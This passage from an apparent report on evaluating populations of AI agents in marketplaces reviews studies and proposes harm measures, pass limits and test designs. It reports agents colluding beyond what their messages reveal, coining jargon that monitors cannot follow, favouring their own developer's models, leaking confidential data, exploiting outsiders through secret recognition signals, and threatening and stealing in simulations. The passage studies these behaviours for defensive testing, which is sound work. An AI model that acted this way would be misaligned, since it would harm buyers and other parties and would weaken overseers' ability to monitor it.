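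One result did recur across the two studies. The Grok 4.3 world died out on the fourth day, much like the Grok 4.1 Fast world in the earlier study. The repeat makes chance a less likely explanation for the earlier collapse. But both worlds came from the same company and had similar rules, so the cause could be a bad match between Grok models and this environment.

In the most discussed finding, agents gave ordinary words new meanings and coined phrases that other agents adopted, until the researchers could no longer understand many of the messages. La Nación reports that the share of unintelligible messages came close to 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and passed 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% with DeepSeek and almost always stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. In the mixed world, "cold read" became the term for an independent check to settle a dispute, and agents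 used it 1,472 times.

Private vocabularies also formed in single-model worlds, so they do not require a mix of models. Differences between models still matter for joint tests, because an evaluator whose monitoring works well on Qwen agents may be unable to follow a population that includes Gemini agents. The evaluator would only find this out by testing the monitoring on that population.

Exame reports that Satya Nitta, Emergence AI's chief executive, sees clear evidence that the agents try to be less transparent. The growth of jargon alone is weak evidence for this, because groups can also develop shorthand for convenience. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that the agents were neither told to invent expressions nor rewarded for it, and that he and his colleagues have studied the same process in simple models and in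 groups of people. To show concealment, researchers would need to find, for example, that agents switch to jargon when they believe someone is watching.

### Agents that favour their own developer's models

A marketplace operator might worry that a buyer's agent will prefer suppliers whose agents come from the same developer. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that such a preference can exist. It covers 999 games with 49 models, so it avoids the main weakness of Emergence World.

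The game resembles the television show *Survivor*. Software draws seven different models at random and gives them anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the players talk in private, make a public pitch and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. Murphy tested whether eliminated players were more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer when the other finalist came from a different one. He compared their votes with those of players from other developers who faced finalists from the same developer, so that a developer's general popularity would not be mistaken for favoritism among its own models.

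Across 3,601 voter-finalist pairs, sharing a developer raised the probability of a vote for that finalist by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The estimates for individual developers are less certain.

| Finalist's developer | Increase in the probability of a vote from the same developer's models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
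| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's estimate is statistically significant on its own. Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but the Google and xAI estimates are compatible with no effect. The estimates do not show that Anthropic's models are less partial than Google's.

A preference of this size would sometimes change the winner. If the other four voters are each equally likely to choose either finalist, they split two against two 37.5% of the time, and the fifth vote decides the game only in those cases. One voter with the average preference would therefore raise its favourite's chance of winning by about three percentage points, or about six with the OpenAI estimate. Several voters from the same developer would have a larger effect, and in a market the advantage would apply to every purchase involving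 such a choice.

The cause has not been established. The names were anonymous, so voters could not see which developer had made a finalist. They may have recognised a familiar style, or models from one developer may value the same kind of argument without recognising each other. Private conversations earlier in the game could also have created alliances between similar models. The analysis does not adjust for how persuasive each finalist was, and the set of available models changed over time. If an unusually strong OpenAI model joined when many voters also came from OpenAI, some of its success could look like favouritism.

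An experiment could separate some of these explanations by having a different model rewrite every pitch in a neutral style. If the preference disappeared, style would probably be the cause, and a marketplace operator could reduce the problem by requiring offers in a standard form. If the preference persisted, the operator would have to examine the offers' content and how the agents weigh it.

The result also complicates the rankings, in which OpenAI models took the top three places. Murphy's scoring method assumes that a model's skill does not depend on which other models are playing. If models from the same developer support each other, part of a model's score may come from that support, and Murphy acknowledges that this conflicts with the scoring method. A joint evaluation that ranks agents would face the same problem whenever one developer supplies a large share of the participants.

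The game had low stakes, and its players voted for a winner rather than buying anything. A buying agent with a clear budget and specification has less room for taste than a player judging a speech. The preference may be stronger when two offers are almost equal than when one is plainly better.

### Agents with real tools and real users

Experiments in simulated towns and games do not show how agents behave when they have working email accounts and computers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) reports on six agents that operated for two weeks on a live server of the chat service Discord. They had email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted access to a command line, and were instructed to help any researcher who asked. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses. The researchers found ten vulnerabilities and observed six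 cases of safe behaviour.

This environment is closer to deployment than a simulated town where agents fight each other. But people supplied much of the pressure and decided what to try next as they went along, so the ratio of ten vulnerabilities to six safe behaviours is not a failure rate. Shapira describes one deployment, which shows what can go wrong but not whether a different set of agents would have handled the same requests better. An evaluator could use such a study to find scenarios, then repeat them with controlled mixes of agents.

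### Which findings can be attributed to the mixture

Only the voting study combines many repetitions with randomly drawn groups. Its evidence is about agents that share a developer, not about mixing agents in general. The table also includes the maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues.

| Finding | Observed once or repeated | Did the mixture cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude agent threatens and steals in a mixed world (Akkil and colleagues) | One episode in one reported run | Not shown; the agent was retaliating for arson, and its counterpart in the Claude world took fewer than half as many actions |
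| Grok agents break fewer rules in a mixed world (Akkil and colleagues) | One reported run | Not shown; the Grok agents held three roles in the mixed world and ten in their own |
| GPT-5-mini agents break rules about equally often in both worlds (Akkil and colleagues) | One reported run | No clear effect, but only two such agents were in the mixed world |
| Worlds with only Grok agents die out by the fourth day (Akkil and colleagues; La Nación) | Repeated with two Grok versions | No, these worlds were not mixed |
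| Agents develop a vocabulary that people cannot follow (La Nación) | Seen in several worlds | A mixture is not necessary, since it also happened in single-model worlds |
| Models vote more often for finalists from their own developer (Murphy) | Repeated across many games | A shared developer predicts the vote, in a common game with random line-ups; the mechanism is unknown |
| Agents with real tools have ten vulnerabilities (Shapira) | One two-week deployment | Not shown; there was no second group for comparison |
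| Different models disagree more often in mazes than copies do (Davidson and colleagues) | Repeated across pairs | Differences between models matter, but some of the mixed pairs came from one developer |

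## Deciding which harms to measure

The operator of the server marketplace may worry that agents will collude, but an evaluator cannot test for collusion until someone has decided what it would look like in the records. To measure a harm, the evaluator needs an event that the test can record, a unit for counting it and a comparison that shows whether the count is high. The evaluator also needs to know how the count could be misleading.

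Overspending is a simple example. The event to count is an order above the spending limit in force at the time, and the unit is one negotiation. The comparison could be the same agent buying from fixed-price sellers, which would show whether negotiating with other agents makes overspending more common. The measure is misleading if the agent rarely buys anything, because it then has few chances to overspend.

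### From worries to observable events

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together. In *conflict*, agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

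An experiment on driving rules shows why it matters which events an evaluation counts. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both trained models followed a valid rule, so an evaluation would have detected the problem by counting blocked emergency vehicles, but not by counting each agent's rule violations.

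The three failures may also change in different directions as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing objectives that other people do not share. A single score for "multi-agent safety" could therefore rise even as collusion increased.

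A standard should also include separate measures for four harms: errors that spread, leaks between agents, exhaustion of shared resources, and dangerous abilities that only the group has. The categories overlap. Hammond and colleagues, for example, treat the exhaustion of a shared resource as a form of conflict.

| Harm | Observable event | Unit | Comparison | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
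| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to reach it | Joint task | One agent with all the information and tools | A group can succeed because one agent does all the work |
| Conflict | A negotiation fails although both sides could have gained from a deal | Negotiation | The deals that both sides' limits allow | An agent that gives in to every demand causes no conflict |
| Collusion | Sellers earn more than they would under competition | Market run | Competitive and monopoly profit | Profits can be high without an agreement |
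| Spreading errors | Agents act on a false statement that the evaluator gave to one of them | Planted error | The same scenario without the error | Agents that ignore all messages also stop errors |
| Leaks between agents | A confidential fact reaches an agent that should not have it | Confidential fact | What the agents had to share to do the task | A search for exact wording misses paraphrases |
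| Exhaustion of a shared resource | The resource falls too low to recover | Run | The same agents with ample supply; the best sustainable use | Agents that never touch the resource get a perfect score |
| Abilities only the group has | A group completes a dangerous task that no member completes alone | Task | Agents working separately with the same total budget | A group with a larger budget may simply make more attempts |

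To measure how errors spread, an evaluator would have to design much of the test from scratch, since Li and colleagues found that none of the 40 benchmarks they catalogued tests how failures cascade from agent to agent. The evaluator would have to decide whether to count agents that believe an error or only those that act on it. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had some agents repeat a false claim about a colleague's availability while a group was scheduling meetings. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the quality of the final schedule often changed less than their beliefs did, so counting the agents that believed the claim would have overstated the damage.

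For leaks, the evaluator's main decision is where to look. In AgentLeak, a benchmark described by Li and colleagues, checking only the agents' final outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations, so the evaluator also needs to read the messages between agents, their shared memory and what they send to their tools. In MAGPIE, another benchmark they describe, agents have to share some facts to complete a task and keep others private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, despite explicit instructions not to.

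### Measuring collusion

Research on pricing algorithms often measures collusion by comparing the sellers' profit with two benchmarks:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a single firm that controlled the whole market. Suppose the suppliers' agents earn a total of 17, when they would earn 10 under competition and 20 as a monopoly. The index is (17 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.7, so the suppliers have captured 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. The index can fall below zero in a price war.

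The index is easier to compare across markets than a markup. The 22% markup that Keppo and colleagues found could be close to the monopoly level where customers can easily go elsewhere, but far below it where they have no alternative.

A high index does not prove that the sellers agreed on anything. The index depends on benchmarks that the evaluator calculates from costs, demand and capacity. If limited stock meant that the suppliers would have earned 15 even under competition, the same observed profit would give an index of only 0.4. The evaluator can calculate both benchmarks in a simulated market, where it sets these conditions, but has to estimate them in a real one.

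Even when measured against the right benchmarks, profits can be high because the agents never try a lower price, or because they all learned the same cautious pricing habits in training. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to say that simple algorithms intend to collude. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, which involves communication, and tacit collusion, which does not, may also not hold for AI agents.

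To test what keeps prices high, an evaluator can force one seller to cut its price for a single round. If the others respond with deep cuts and everyone later returns to the high price, the sellers are behaving as if they punish undercutting. If the others don't react, the high price probably has another cause. Neither result settles whether there was an agreement in the legal sense, but buyers pay too much either way, so a standard can limit the index without proof of an agreement.

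A low index does not rule out an attempt to collude either, since agents may agree to collude and then fail. To compare what agents said with what they did, Nakamura and colleagues gave groups of them cooperative jobs such as assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients. They calculated each agent's *regret*, or how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. If two suspected partners have an average regret of 1 and the other agents an average of 4, the partners have an advantage of 3. Separately, an AI grader scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

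The test covered 19 models and compared runs in which two agents had a private channel with runs in which all agents shared one channel. When the instructions told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, their advantage increased with 15 models, and the grader's score rose by at least one point with 15. Without that instruction, their advantage increased with 11 models, but the grader's score rose by at least one point with only two. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of collusion that the messages do not reveal.

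The evidence for that reading is weak. Any increase in advantage counted, however small, while the messages had to score a full point higher. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in at least 11 of the 19 models about a third of the time. The two scores were also only weakly correlated across models (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it), so an evaluator cannot substitute one for the other and should report both. Agents may also hide messages in innocent-looking text, so a clean transcript does not rule out an agreement.

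### Measuring the exhaustion of a shared resource

Agents in a marketplace share resources such as server capacity. The best-known test of whether language-model agents can preserve a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In it, groups of agents fish in a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or run factories that pollute the same river. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

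*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. A variant in *Theory of Scene* (2026) has simple rules that help show why survival time and total yield should be measured together. A pool starts with up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, all agents take what they want at the same time, and the remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5. The table shows the results for five agents that start with a full pool and share what is left if they ask for more than it holds.

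| What each agent takes | Rounds survived | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per round | 12 of 12 | 60 |
| 10 units per round | 12 of 12 | 600 |
| 12 units per round | 2 of 12 | 160 |
| 10 units per round, then 20 in the last round | 11 of 12 | 650 |

Measuring only survival would not distinguish the first group from the second, although the second gets ten times as much from the pool. The third group takes only two units more per agent than the second, but it destroys the pool in the third round and loses almost three quarters of the yield. The fourth group has the highest possible yield because it empties the pool when no later rounds depend on it. An evaluator should therefore hide the number of rounds from the agents. Otherwise, the evaluation may count a sensible response to the end of the test as a failure.

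Survival can also be a misleading measure if the group gets smaller. In the version of GovSim used in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can write their own rules and remove a member, so a fishery might survive because the group expelled someone who depended on it. The study therefore also reports how often the whole community survived. Self-government raised this rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed everyone.

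*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative results for more recent models. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds without communicating. Each copy had to keep its own electricity supply going. The instructions warned that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could supply later, but did not ask the copies to preserve it.

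The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the *reserve gap*, which is how far the reserve fell below that level, as a share of the level and averaged over all rounds. If half full is 30 kilowatt-hours and the reserve holds 15 at the end of every round, the gap is 0.5. The researchers varied how quickly the reserve refilled, while the agents' combined need for energy from it stayed at 11 kilowatt-hours per round.

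| Fastest refill per round | Average reserve gap across the three models |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh (more than needed) | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh (exactly what is needed) | 0 to 0.005 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 to 0.58 |

The control condition, with ample supply, shows that the instructions alone did not make the agents drain the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a planner acting for the whole group could have avoided any gap under the same rules, for example by switching off some demand, so the depletion was avoidable. Whether it was irrational depends on how much each agent values future supply. Selfish optimisers that valued each round at 95% of the one before would have preserved the reserve, but at 90% they would have drained it about as badly as the models did.

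Comparing agents with people helps a deployer judge whether replacing staff with agents will make things worse. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of people usually finished with some of a shared resource left, while groups of language-model agents tended to use it all up.

None of these results covers a marketplace with unequal participants. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to harvest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used four copies of one model in every run. In a marketplace, one supplier may send more requests than all the others combined. A test for such a marketplace should reproduce that inequality and report how much each agent took as well as the total.

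### Measuring usefulness as well

Agents that refuse to deal with anyone would be useless to the companies that deployed them, but they would do very well on most of these measures. They would not overspend, leak data or drain a reserve. With the figures from the collusion example, sellers that make no sales and no profit would have an index of −1, far below any limit.

This weakness is common. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, and that just one explicitly tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests. ST-WebAgentBench, which measures both safety and task completion, counts a web task as complete only if the agent also followed the applicable policies. On average, agents' completion rate under this rule was less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate.

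Even when an evaluator counts completed tasks, measuring failures per attempt can hide a high failure rate among those tasks. Suppose two populations of agents each attempt 100 negotiations. The first closes 80 deals and overspends in 4 of them, while the second closes 10 and overspends in 1. The second population overspends less often per attempt (1% against 4%) but more often per deal (10% against 5%). A report should therefore give the numbers of attempts, deals and failures, so that readers can calculate either rate.

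A single score for safety and usefulness would need weights that set how many extra sales make up for a leak. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid this by reporting the reserve gap separately from the amount of energy that agents had to buy from the grid. A group that never used the reserve would have no gap but would have to buy a lot of energy. A marketplace could likewise set a minimum for completed deals and a maximum for each harm, so that doing well on one measure could not make up for failing another.

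An evaluator cannot tell from a completed deal how the agents reached it, just as some of the truces in Anthropic's experiment did not show the sabotage that came before them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, for example by counting the constraints that agents violated.

### Rule-based checks and AI graders

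An evaluator can detect a harm with a fixed rule or ask a language model to judge the record. Rules are better when the harm leaves a definite trace. A program can compare an order with a spending limit, check whether a file still exists or calculate profits from a list of sales. These checks give the same answer every time, and anyone with the records can repeat them. Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues, 28 use rules, seven use AI graders, four use both and one relies on human-written scoring guides.

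Rules miss whatever their writers did not anticipate. A search for a confidential price of "$9,400" would not catch an agent that wrote "just under nine and a half thousand". Deciding whether a message is a threat, a lie or an offer to fix prices usually requires interpreting it. An AI grader can do this for thousands of messages, which would be prohibitively expensive with human reviewers.

Li and colleagues give rough estimates for three kinds of error in AI graders. When a grader compares two answers, its verdict is inconsistent about 40% of the time if their order changes. Longer answers get scores about 15% higher, and graders favour their own output by 5% to 7%. This self-preference is a particular problem in a joint evaluation, where the grader may come from the same developer as one of the participants. Removing the agents' names may not be enough, since Murphy found a preference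 for models from the same developer even when players were anonymous.

When a harm is rare, even an accurate grader can greatly overstate how often it occurs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 negotiations contain an offer to fix prices, and the grader flags 90% of these but also 5% of the rest. It will correctly flag 9 negotiations and wrongly flag about 50. The reported rate would be nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%, and a marketplace with a limit of 2% would reject a population of agents that should pass.

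Evaluators can reduce these problems by having people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged records to estimate false positives and false negatives. They can also use graders from several developers, repeat any comparison with the order reversed, and publish the exact grading instructions. For an outcome such as a payment or a deletion, the rule-based check should determine the result, and the grader can help explain how it happened.

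### Who sets the pass marks

Reid and colleagues point out that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor, and they leave it to the deploying organisation to decide which risks to accept. This works when the deployer bears the loss. For example, a buyer can reasonably decide to accept overspending in 2% of negotiations.

Suppliers profit from collusion at buyers' expense, so they should not decide how much of it is acceptable. The marketplace operator could set the limit as a condition of entry, but if it earns a commission on sales, it also benefits from higher prices. Buyers or a competition authority would have more reason to insist on a strict limit. A standard could let the limit vary between markets but fix the method for setting it. It could also require the operator to consult those who would bear the harm and to publish the limit before the test, so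 that nobody can adjust it to the results.

The limit can apply to each agent or to the population. Suppose 50 buying agents each overspend in 1% of negotiations, independently. If each negotiates once, the chance that at least one overspends is about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, each agent would need a failure rate of about 0.1%. A limit for individual agents that seems strict in a small market can therefore be too loose in a large one.

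Limits on individual agents also miss harms that no agent causes alone. In the energy experiment, no single withdrawal broke a rule, yet together the withdrawals drained the reserve. Darius and colleagues recommend assessing such effects across the whole system.

A population average can hide one dangerous agent. In Emergence World's mixed town, the average for all ten agents would have hidden how often the arsonist Flora broke the rules. A standard therefore needs limits for individual agents as well as for the population. The individual limits should cover acts that are unacceptable whichever other agents are present, such as spending money without authority or passing on confidential data. The population limits should cover collusion, resource exhaustion and other joint outcomes. If a population exceeds its limit, that mix of agents fails, but deciding which developer is responsible requires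 further analysis.

Any limit also needs a stated level of confidence, because a short test can miss a rare failure. To show with 95% confidence that a population overspends in fewer than 2% of negotiations, an evaluator would need about 150 independent negotiations without a failure. For leaks of payment details, a marketplace may want a limit of one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 negotiations without a leak. Where that is too expensive, the operator can restrict what the agents can do, for example by denying them access to payment details.

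## Choosing which agents to test together

After deciding which harms to measure, the operator of the server marketplace has to decide which agents the evaluator should put in each run. Suppose six kinds of agent trade there, where each kind is a different combination of model, harness and instructions, and each run includes 12 agents. There are far too many possible mixes of agents to test them all.

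To count the compositions, picture the 12 agents in a row with five dividers separating the six kinds. Each way of placing the dividers among the 17 positions gives a different composition, so their number is

C(17, 5) = 17! / (12! × 5!) = 6,188.

Running each composition 20 times would take 123,760 runs, which would cost more than $1.2 million at $10 a run. The number of compositions is even higher when agents have different roles. If six of the agents buy and six sell, there are 462 ways to fill each side and therefore 213,444 compositions.

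### A plan with 22 compositions

Manufacturers who blend materials have a similar problem. They can test a few blends and use an equation to estimate the rest. The statistician Henry Scheffé proposed such equations in 1958, as Draper and Pukelsheim recount. The one that allows for effects between pairs is

y = Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here y is the expected result, such as the overspending rate, and xᵢ is the share of kind i in the population. The first sum runs over the six kinds and the second over the 15 pairs. Each bᵢ is the expected result when every agent is of kind i. Each bᵢⱼ measures how far the expected result for a mixture of i and j departs from the weighted average of bᵢ and bⱼ.

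*Simplex-lattice designs*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example of blending plastics for yarn. In a test of elongation, polyethylene alone averaged 11.7 and polystyrene 9.4, but an even blend of the two averaged 15.3. By contrast, polystyrene and polypropylene together averaged 10.5, below the 12.9 midway between their separate results.

For six kinds of agent, the equation has 21 unknowns. The evaluator can estimate them from six populations of a single kind and 15 populations split evenly between two kinds. The evaluator can then test one more population, with two agents of each kind, to check whether the equation holds when all six kinds are present. Testing these 22 compositions takes 440 runs, which would cost $4,400.

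Suppose a population of A agents overspends in 2% of negotiations, a population of B agents in 4%, and an even mixture in 7%. The average of the first two rates is 3%, so mixing adds four percentage points. In an even mixture xᵢxⱼ is ¼, so bᵢⱼ is four times the added amount, or 16. For nine A agents and three B agents, the equation then gives 1.5 + 1 + 3 = 5.5%. The evaluator can make this estimate without running that mixture, but with 20 runs per composition it is rough.

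Testing the equal mixture can show that the equation omits an effect. If the single-kind populations overspend in 2% of negotiations on average and the pairs in 3.5%, the equation predicts 4.5% for the equal mixture. A measured rate of 12% would suggest an effect that occurs only when three or more kinds of agent interact, such as when one agent makes a false claim, a second repeats it and a third acts on it. But the evaluator could not tell which of the 20 possible trios was responsible. Testing every trio, with four agents of each kind, would take another 400 runs.

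The plan also provides little evidence about rare agents, since each kind has six places in a mixed pair and two in the equal mixture. For one B agent among 11 A agents, the equation predicts overspending in 3.4% of negotiations. This prediction assumes that the effect grows smoothly with B's share, but a single agent can sometimes do most of the damage, as the arsonist Flora did in Emergence World. If one B agent were enough to cause overspending, the true rate could be as high as with six.

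An evaluator can address this by testing one agent of each kind among 11 agents of each other kind. That adds 30 compositions and 600 runs, bringing the total to 1,040 runs, still less than 1% of the full count. NIST also recommends adding mixtures of all the components when the aim is to predict how such mixtures behave. For a marketplace, the obvious mixture to add is the one the operator expects.

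The evaluator also needs to vary which agents fill which roles. In an even mixture of A and B, the buyers could all be A agents, all be B agents, or be some of each. These arrangements may give different results, just as o3 and gpt-4.1-mini did better in the maze experiments when o3 spoke first. Testing every pair both with A agents as all the buyers and with B agents as all the buyers would take 30 compositions instead of 15.

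The equation uses only proportions, so it also cannot predict how results change as the population grows. In the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the markup depended on the number of sellers even when all the sellers were alike. If the real marketplace has hundreds of agents, the evaluator should repeat a few tests with more agents in the same proportions and see whether the results change.

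### Focal and background agents in Melting Pot

Testing one stranger among 11 similar agents is close to the method of Melting Pot, a suite of games for measuring how well agents deal with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the share could change from day to day, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

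In a Melting Pot test, developers can use a game's rules and layout to train their agents. In one game, for example, players eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The organisers separately create background players and keep them out of the developers' training. For the test, they put agents from the developer's focal population in the same game as some of the background players. The focal agents get no further training, and the score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

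The organisers vary how many places each side gets. In *resident mode*, focal agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers. In *visitor mode*, they are the minority and must adapt to the strangers' habits. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like it. The marketplace plan already includes all three modes. Its single-kind populations correspond to the third, and a run with 11 A agents and one B agent tests A as a resident and B as a visitor.

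Agents that did well with agents like themselves did not always do well with unfamiliar ones. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust when placed with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this method, with four games and 51 test scenarios whose background players the contestants had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best baseline. The entries were reinforcement-learning systems and hand-written programs for simple graphical games, so the scores are not evidence about today's language-model agents. The way the contestants exploited the scoring is more relevant.

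The top-ranked entry in the Melting Pot Contest 2023 was a set of hand-written rules. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents opened a territory game with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, the agents treated it as a background player and a potential target. High-scoring teams in the contest often left the background players badly off. In one case, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

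Suppliers' agents could do something similar with a phrase that only agents from the same developer use. They could offer good prices to buyers that gave the right reply and worse prices to others. A score based only on the supplier's profit would reward this. The favouritism in *Agent Island* suggests that such a phrase might emerge without anyone programming it.

One safeguard is to compare what the background agents earn with and without the focal agents, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) proposes as a way to detect harm to others. The contest calculated the background agents' rewards but did not use them in the ranking. A marketplace test should set a limit on this harm, because a developer has little reason to avoid it if only the focal score counts.

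### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social games on a reality show. A language model acted as game master and decided what happened after each action.

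From September to November 2024, the teams could test their agents on public scenarios and see their scores. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 new scenarios, as residents and as visitors, with background players the teams had not seen. Most of these players were open to cooperation, but some were not, so the organisers could check whether an agent let others exploit it. Finally, the five highest-rated entries and a baseline agent played with one another.

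Agents averaged 0.426 with unfamiliar partners, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development. The organisers do not give the size of the drop, but they suspect that these agents were fitted too closely to the public scenarios.

The ranking also changed when the partners changed. The entry that led against the organisers' background players came last of six in the final by Elo rating, and the entry that had been fourth won. Some of this could be chance, because only 26 Elo points separated the top five before the final, which gives the leader an expected win rate of about 54% against the fifth. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth in the final, above the baseline. But all four methods agreed on the winner,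 so a marketplace would be taking a risk if it picked the best agent from results with one set of partners.

Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters that was more than two years old by October 2026. Teams could change only the software around the model, which gave those with small budgets a fair chance but meant that the contest compared that software, not different developers' models. Smith and colleagues note that the model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, so a current model could do much better. An evaluator can reuse the contest's procedure but should not use its scores to predict how agents behave in a marketplace today.

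### Four ways to choose the background

The question a test can answer depends on which background agents it includes. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which published the report by Reid and colleagues, expects companies' agents to interact with those of partners, customers, suppliers and "unknown external parties". No single rule for choosing background agents covers all of these cases.

| How to choose background agents | Question the test can answer | Main weakness |
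|---|---|---|
| By their share of real deployment | How often will this agent fail in the current market? | Rare agents hardly appear |
| Worst plausible partners | How badly can a partner make it fail? | The result is not a failure rate for ordinary use |
| Held-out partners | Does it cope with agents its developer did not prepare for? | Partners stay secret only for a short time |
| Reference agents | Has it improved, and how does it compare with agents tested elsewhere? | Developers can tune their agents to them |

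An operator that wants to use *shares of real deployment* has to decide what to count. One kind of agent may have 5% of the accounts but take part in 40% of the negotiations, and for most harms the share of negotiations matters more. The operator can count negotiations itself, but may have to ask deployers which model and harness they use.

If the evaluator fills each of the 12 places at random according to these shares, an agent with a share of 1% will appear in about 11% of runs. That is about two runs out of 20, too few to estimate how often agents overspend when it is present. The evaluator can instead include the rare agent in half of the runs, then weight the results by how often each situation occurs in the market. If agents overspend in 30% of negotiations in runs with the rare agent and in 2% in runs without it, the weighted rate is 5.2%.

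The Melting Pot organisers' background players are a useful starting point for *worst plausible partners*. They included free riders, aggressors, and players that stopped cooperating for good once someone betrayed them. In the marketplace, the equivalents could be a supplier that promises stock it does not have, or one that hides instructions in a product description. The standard needs to define "plausible", or an evaluator could make any agent fail by inventing an all-powerful opponent. It could limit these partners to actions that the marketplace's rules and technical controls allow.

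A fixed list of bad partners will miss weaknesses specific to one agent. Evaluators can look for these by trying a tactic, reading the response and adjusting the next attempt. They should put the same effort into testing every developer's agent, because otherwise the most heavily tested agent will look the least safe. They should report the failures they find this way separately from the failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often agents will meet such partners.

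*Held-out partners* prevent developers from preparing for the exact test, but each use reveals something about the test. For ten days of the Melting Pot contest, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and could change their agents in response, so almost a quarter of the final test was no longer completely new. Trivedi and colleagues also concluded that the final scenarios had been too similar to the practice ones.

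The problem is greater when an agent runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can read all the hidden partner's messages and train the agent's next version on them. The evaluator should therefore keep a supply of unused partners and treat each one as public after its first test with a hosted agent.

With *reference agents*, an agent tested in March and another tested in September can face identical partners. The evaluator needs to keep a copy of each reference agent's model and harness, which is practical with an open-weight model but not with one that its developer can withdraw.

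Reference agents also need checking before use. For Melting Pot, designers specified a behaviour, such as cleaning the river only while others clean it, and trained a player to behave that way. They then watched the player with others for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected it if it behaved differently. A reference buyer meant to bargain hard should pass a similar check, since its language model might give in too easily.

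Two agents that do well with a reference agent can still fail with each other. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a reference car that moved right for ambulances would have worked with one trained model and failed with the other. Reference agents are therefore most useful in a fixed part of every test, alongside the agents that trade in the marketplace.

### Open-weight, customised and old agents

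Anyone, including an evaluator, can download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are public, without asking its developer. Some users will retrain the model or remove its safeguards. The evaluator cannot test every variant, but it can test the original and the most widely used variants, and treat a version without safeguards as one of the worst plausible partners. It also has to choose a harness, and its report should not present a result from a single harness as a property of the model.

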